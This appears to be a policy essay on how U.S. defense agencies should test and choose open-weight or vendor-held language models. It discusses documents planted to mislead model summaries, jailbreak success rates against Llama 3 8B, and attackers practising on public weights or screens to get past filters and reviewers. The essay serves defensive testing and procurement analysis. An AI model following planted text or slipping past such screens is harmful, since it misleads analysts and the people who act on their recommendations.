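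Testers therefore have to follow each document through the whole system. Suppose they plant 200 documents. The screen stops 50, and the model produces a misleading summary from 60 of the other 150. Reviewers catch 51 of those summaries, and the remaining 9 change what an analyst recommends. Of the planted documents, 30 percent led to a bad answer and 4.5 percent led to harm. A vendor would prefer to quote the second figure, but it depends on reviewers catching 85 percent of the bad summaries. If tired reviewers caught only half, the rate of harm would rise to 15 percent.

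*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, makes the general case for reporting safety results both with and without a model's protections. Its example uses models that are now old, but the reasoning still applies. OpenAI's o1 had a lot of dangerous knowledge but usually refused to share it, so it seemed safe to offer through a controlled service as long as nobody stole the weights. For a government system, testers should switch off the screen, the output check and the human review one at a time, so that the agency knows which of them is keeping the rate down and how bad things would get if that one failed.

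The figures also need a baseline. Some ordinary documents will lead to wrong recommendations without any attack, and foreign propaganda misled analysts long before they had language models. If planted documents mislead analysts who work by hand in 8 cases out of 200, a system misled in 9 is hardly worse. The comparison should cover usefulness too. An unnamed official told DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official blamed restrictions on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, that kept users from building agents or connecting the model to their inboxes. Those restrictions are similar to the ones that protect a system from planted text, and this is one person's estimate of how much they slow work down.

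A small test cannot show that harm is very rare. If none of 60 independent campaigns does harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To claim a rate below 1 percent, an agency would need about 300 campaigns with no harmful outcomes. At ten planted documents per campaign, analysts would have to review 3,000. In practice, an agency would run the automated stages on thousands of documents and the human review on a sample, then combine the results. This is reasonable if the summaries in the sample are about as hard to judge as those that get past the automated checks.

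Acceptance also lapses when the agency adds a new adapter, filter, tool or set of standing instructions, because the result is a different system that has to be tested again. Many Pentagon projects may not be able to keep this up. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but the office that helps teach staff the department's guidelines had filled only 3 of its 10 authorized positions by February.

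### What ten attempts could achieve

An adversary needs one success and can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the two attack rates for Llama 3 8B (12.4 percent for GCG and 75.8 percent for PGP), with and without a hypothetical screen that stops nine in ten attempts. All figures are percentages.

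| Attack | One attempt | Ten attempts | Fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, no screen | 12.4 | 73 | 99.9 |
| GCG, with the screen | 1.2 | 12 | 46 |
| PGP, no screen | 75.8 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |
| PGP, with the screen | 7.6 | 55 | 98 |

A weak attack that faces no screen is more likely to succeed within ten attempts (73 percent) than a strong attack that has to pass a good screen (55 percent). The screen greatly reduces the chance of success for both attacks, but an adversary that can make 50 attempts with the stronger attack recovers most of that reduction.

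Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. Ten articles from one outlet go through the same model, the same screen and perhaps the same analyst, who may distrust all ten after catching one. Some goals are also harder to achieve than others. Suppose half of an adversary's possible goals are out of reach and attempts at the other half succeed 24.8 percent of the time. The average is still 12.4 percent, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a randomly chosen goal succeeds falls from 73 percent to 47 percent. In the extreme case where all ten attempts succeed or fail together, that chance is only 12.4 percent.

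Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker, who may do better than the formula predicts by making the ten attempts as different as possible. However the attempts are related, the chance of at least one success is between the rate for a single attempt and ten times that rate. For PGP with the screen, that range is 7.6 to 76 percent. This is too wide to base a decision on, so the test has to measure whole campaigns.

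These figures don't forecast how a government system would perform. The two attack rates come from jailbreaks that reached the model exactly as the attacker wrote them, and the screen is hypothetical. An adversary who can download the screen and practise on it would eventually get more than one in ten jailbreaks past it. The figures also count the model's responses, most of which would do no harm if reviewers and permission limits worked.

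The formula is still useful once an agency has measured its own rates. Suppose its testers find a 5 percent success rate per document. The formula would predict that 40 percent of ten-document campaigns succeed, but only 8 percent of the simulated campaigns do. This would mean the documents tend to fail together, perhaps because a single filter recognises something they share. If so, the agency is safer than the formula predicts, but only until an attacker learns what the filter recognises.

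### The Pentagon's 2026 agreements

An agency that is dissatisfied with an open-weight model's test results can look for a model whose weights the vendor keeps. The Pentagon bought both open-weight and closed models in 2026. The War Department's 1 May announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as companies that are to deploy their technology on classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". The department also says it wants to avoid depending on a single vendor.

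Two of the eight brought open-weight models. Nvidia's agreement centers on its Nemotron family, according to TechSpot. The following month, Palantir announced a Nemotron-based product that lets agencies run and control open models in their own environments, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies*. Anyone can download Nemotron, so an agency that fine-tunes it for classified work faces the same problem as one that fine-tunes Llama.

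Reflection AI, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not released any model when it signed. It announced its first, Beam, on 5 October and published the weights on 16 October. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Beam performs about as well as GLM-5.2 by the company's own tests. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open model that its maker had replaced with a newer version in August. Beam has about 500 billion weights (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). Even stored at 4 bits each, they would take up about 250 gigabytes, far too much for an ordinary laptop. The company also published tools for measuring how fine-tuning changes the model's abilities and safeguards. These would help an agency with part of its acceptance test, but the agency would still have to measure separately whether attacks built on the public Beam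 work on its own version.

OpenAI published much of its position before the May announcement, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Its models run only in the cloud, and it will not put them on edge devices, such as drones or laptops in the field. OpenAI runs and updates the filters around the models itself and has security-cleared staff involved. The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, subject to bans on domestic mass surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and certain high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. An update of 2 March adds that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

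It is unclear whether the May agreement kept all of these terms, because the department did not publish the contracts. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's principles, published two days after her letter, repeat the three bans. An intelligence agency that wanted to use OpenAI's hosted models for the news summaries in the earlier example would have to check whether it is allowed to use them at all.

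The arrangements may change again, because the Pentagon is still working out the general rules almost six months after it announced the agreements. On 27 October it ordered a study of how to bring commercial AI and cloud services onto classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that the study will cover security approvals and how vendors get access to customer data on those networks.

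### Attack exposure and inspection

Keeping the weights private denies an adversary the best target to practise on, but attacks developed on an open model can still work on closed ones, as Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found. An adversary can also open an account and practise on the commercial version, as long as the vendor doesn't notice. How much the adversary learns about a military version this way depends on how similar the two are, which outsiders don't know.

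OpenAI's filters let the company see and block forbidden uses, which Meta's policy on Llama never let Meta do. But OpenAI describes them mainly as a check on its customer. A buyer worried about planted documents should ask what the filters catch when a malicious document reaches an honest user's system.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defends the opposite approach. He argues in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) that outside researchers can inspect open models, find their weaknesses and build defenses. He also thinks a world with one model would be more vulnerable because it would have a "single point of attack". In his view, a downloaded Chinese model need not be dangerous, because a company can customize it and run it in a closed environment that controls what it can reach. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and 22 other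 companies argued in an open letter that month that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity.

Huang is right that inspection helps the defender, who can run white-box tests without asking a vendor's permission. But it helps little if an agency lacks the staff to do it, and the adversary can inspect the public version just as well. Huang's warning that relying on a single model creates a single point of attack is also sound, but it supports using a variety of models more than using open ones. A hundred agencies that all fine-tune Llama 3 8B have much the same weaknesses, so they come close to creating that single point of attack. Two closed models from different vendors might well be a better hedge. A closed environment limits what a hostile model can send out, but it does not keep hostile text from coming in.

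Nvidia has a commercial interest here, and Huang told Axios that free AI should be great for chips. The argument may still be right, but a buyer should want evidence from someone who doesn't sell chips. In *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Masao Dahlgren concluded that open models could give the Defense Department more suppliers, make systems easier to maintain and help with cybersecurity and innovation. He called the evidence preliminary and wanted further work on costs and supply chain security.

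A vendor that keeps its weights private can still disclose much about the system around them. On 20 October the Pentagon issued contract templates to enforce the administration's rules against political bias in AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), which draws on DefenseScoop's reporting. Under the White House memo behind the templates, a company that resells another developer's model may have to reveal the filters, standing instructions and fine-tuning it has added. The memo was not written to address foreign attacks and does not bind national security systems, but security testers need the same information, and a defense buyer could require it by contract.

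### Offline use, changes and dependence on the vendor

OpenAI's terms limit its hosted models to the cloud, which rules them out for work without a reliable connection. Open-weight models are the practical choice for that work, and some of them come from OpenAI, including those that EdgeRunner AI adapted for military laptops. OpenAI relies on cloud-only deployment to keep its hosted models out of autonomous weapons, but it has no such control over open-weight models that others run on their own laptops.

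The choice is less clear when it comes to control over changes. A vendor that runs the model can fix a weakness for every customer on the day it learns of it, while an agency with its own copy of Llama has to make and test the fix itself. But the vendor can also change the model or its filters after the agency's acceptance test, which makes the test result out of date. A contract should require notice of changes and allow time to rerun a fixed set of test documents. An agency's own copy stays the same until the agency changes it, which keeps the test result valid but also gives an adversary years to practise on the same public weights.

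The Pentagon's experience with Anthropic showed it the risk of depending on one vendor. Anthropic's Claude models were among the few available on classified networks, and the company insisted on contract terms barring their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, and early in 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. About six months later, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors' models. He said that, regardless of the dispute, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model".

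The courts have not settled the dispute. In August a federal district judge found the department's actions "illegal and baseless", but Michael said a second designation, under another law, was before the federal appeals court in Washington and remained in force. By late October Anthropic was asking that court's full bench to rehear its challenge, according to The Vanguard USA.

If the agency had downloaded the weights, no vendor could have forced such a move, which is probably the best argument for open models in systems that have to last. The agency would still depend on whoever hosted the model, patched the software and did the fine-tuning. Michael's remedy of using several models from several vendors works for both open and closed models, if the agency has already tested the replacements.

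A vendor's ability to switch off a tool during a crisis is a risk for a commander, but people who worry about what the military will do with AI see it as one of the few limits from outside the government. Warren suspects that the department was using its new suppliers to push Anthropic into dropping its conditions. A developer that releases a model under a licence without forbidden uses has no such leverage to begin with.

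### The case against commercial models of either kind

Some critics question whether militaries should use commercial models at all, open or closed. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that the debate about military AI had concentrated on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where militaries were already using AI and mistakes could kill civilians. They warned that commercial models open new ways to attack a military system and whatever it connects to, and that personal data in these models could help adversaries with surveillance and targeting. They concluded that it may be necessary to keep both military AI and personal data separate from commercial models.

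The evidence on inherited jailbreaks supports part of this argument, but a purpose-built military model could have weaknesses of its own, would cost far more, and would probably perform worse. The argument is strongest for targeting and surveillance, and much weaker for a tool that searches maintenance manuals, where outsiders can't put text into the system and a technician can check the page.

Warren asked the department which tests it runs to compare the accuracy of different companies' models, how it validates targeting information from AI, and why it chose Reflection before that company had released anything. She noted that the department had cited only usage as evidence of success, with 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts. These figures don't show that the answers were right or that the system withstands an attack.

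The department does some testing. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that ChatGPT was added to the approved tools for unclassified work after months of security tests. Tests of classified systems would probably stay secret, and they should where they describe working attacks. But the department could publish its method, the kind of adversary it simulated and whether the system met the target without helping anyone attack the system. Until it does, outsiders have no basis for saying that any model, open or closed, has passed.

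### Which uses to accept

The evidence shows clearer differences in risk between uses than between open and closed models. The risk depends most on whether an outsider can get text into the system, what the model can do with that text, and whether someone checks the result against a source the adversary did not write.

| Use | Decision | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the agency's own manuals, with the source page shown | Accept after ordinary testing | Outsiders cannot easily plant text, and errors are easy to check |
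| Drafting routine documents from material the user supplies | Accept after ordinary testing | The user knows the subject and reads the draft |
| Summarising foreign reports for analysts | Accept with conditions | The blind test above, and independent evidence before any action |
| Updating records from suppliers' emails | Accept with conditions | The model that reads the emails has no tools, and a person approves each change |
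| Answering questions on an offline field laptop | Accept with conditions | Training on unclassified material only, and a plan for capture |
| Reading outside text and issuing commands without approval | Refuse | One successful document is enough to cause harm |
| Serving as the only basis for boarding a ship or choosing a target | Refuse | Neither private weights nor fine-tuning makes a summary true |

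For the two uses at the top, the adversary's copy of the weights makes little difference, so an agency can choose a model by accuracy, cost and the need to work offline. For the two at the bottom, a vendor-held model is no safer, because some attacks work on it too and even an accurate summary of false information misleads the reader.

The choice of model matters most in the middle rows. An agency with a dependable connection should test an open model and a vendor-held model the same way and choose the one that does less harm for the same useful work, unless it needs to be sure that nobody can withdraw the model. For the field laptop, there may be no vendor-held candidate, so the choice is between an open model and no model. A medic or mechanic who would otherwise have only a paper manual may reasonably accept more risk than an analyst at headquarters who has other sources.

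Conditions work only if someone enforces them, so an agency that cannot staff the blind test, or doesn't know who will monitor the system next year, should keep to the first two rows for now.
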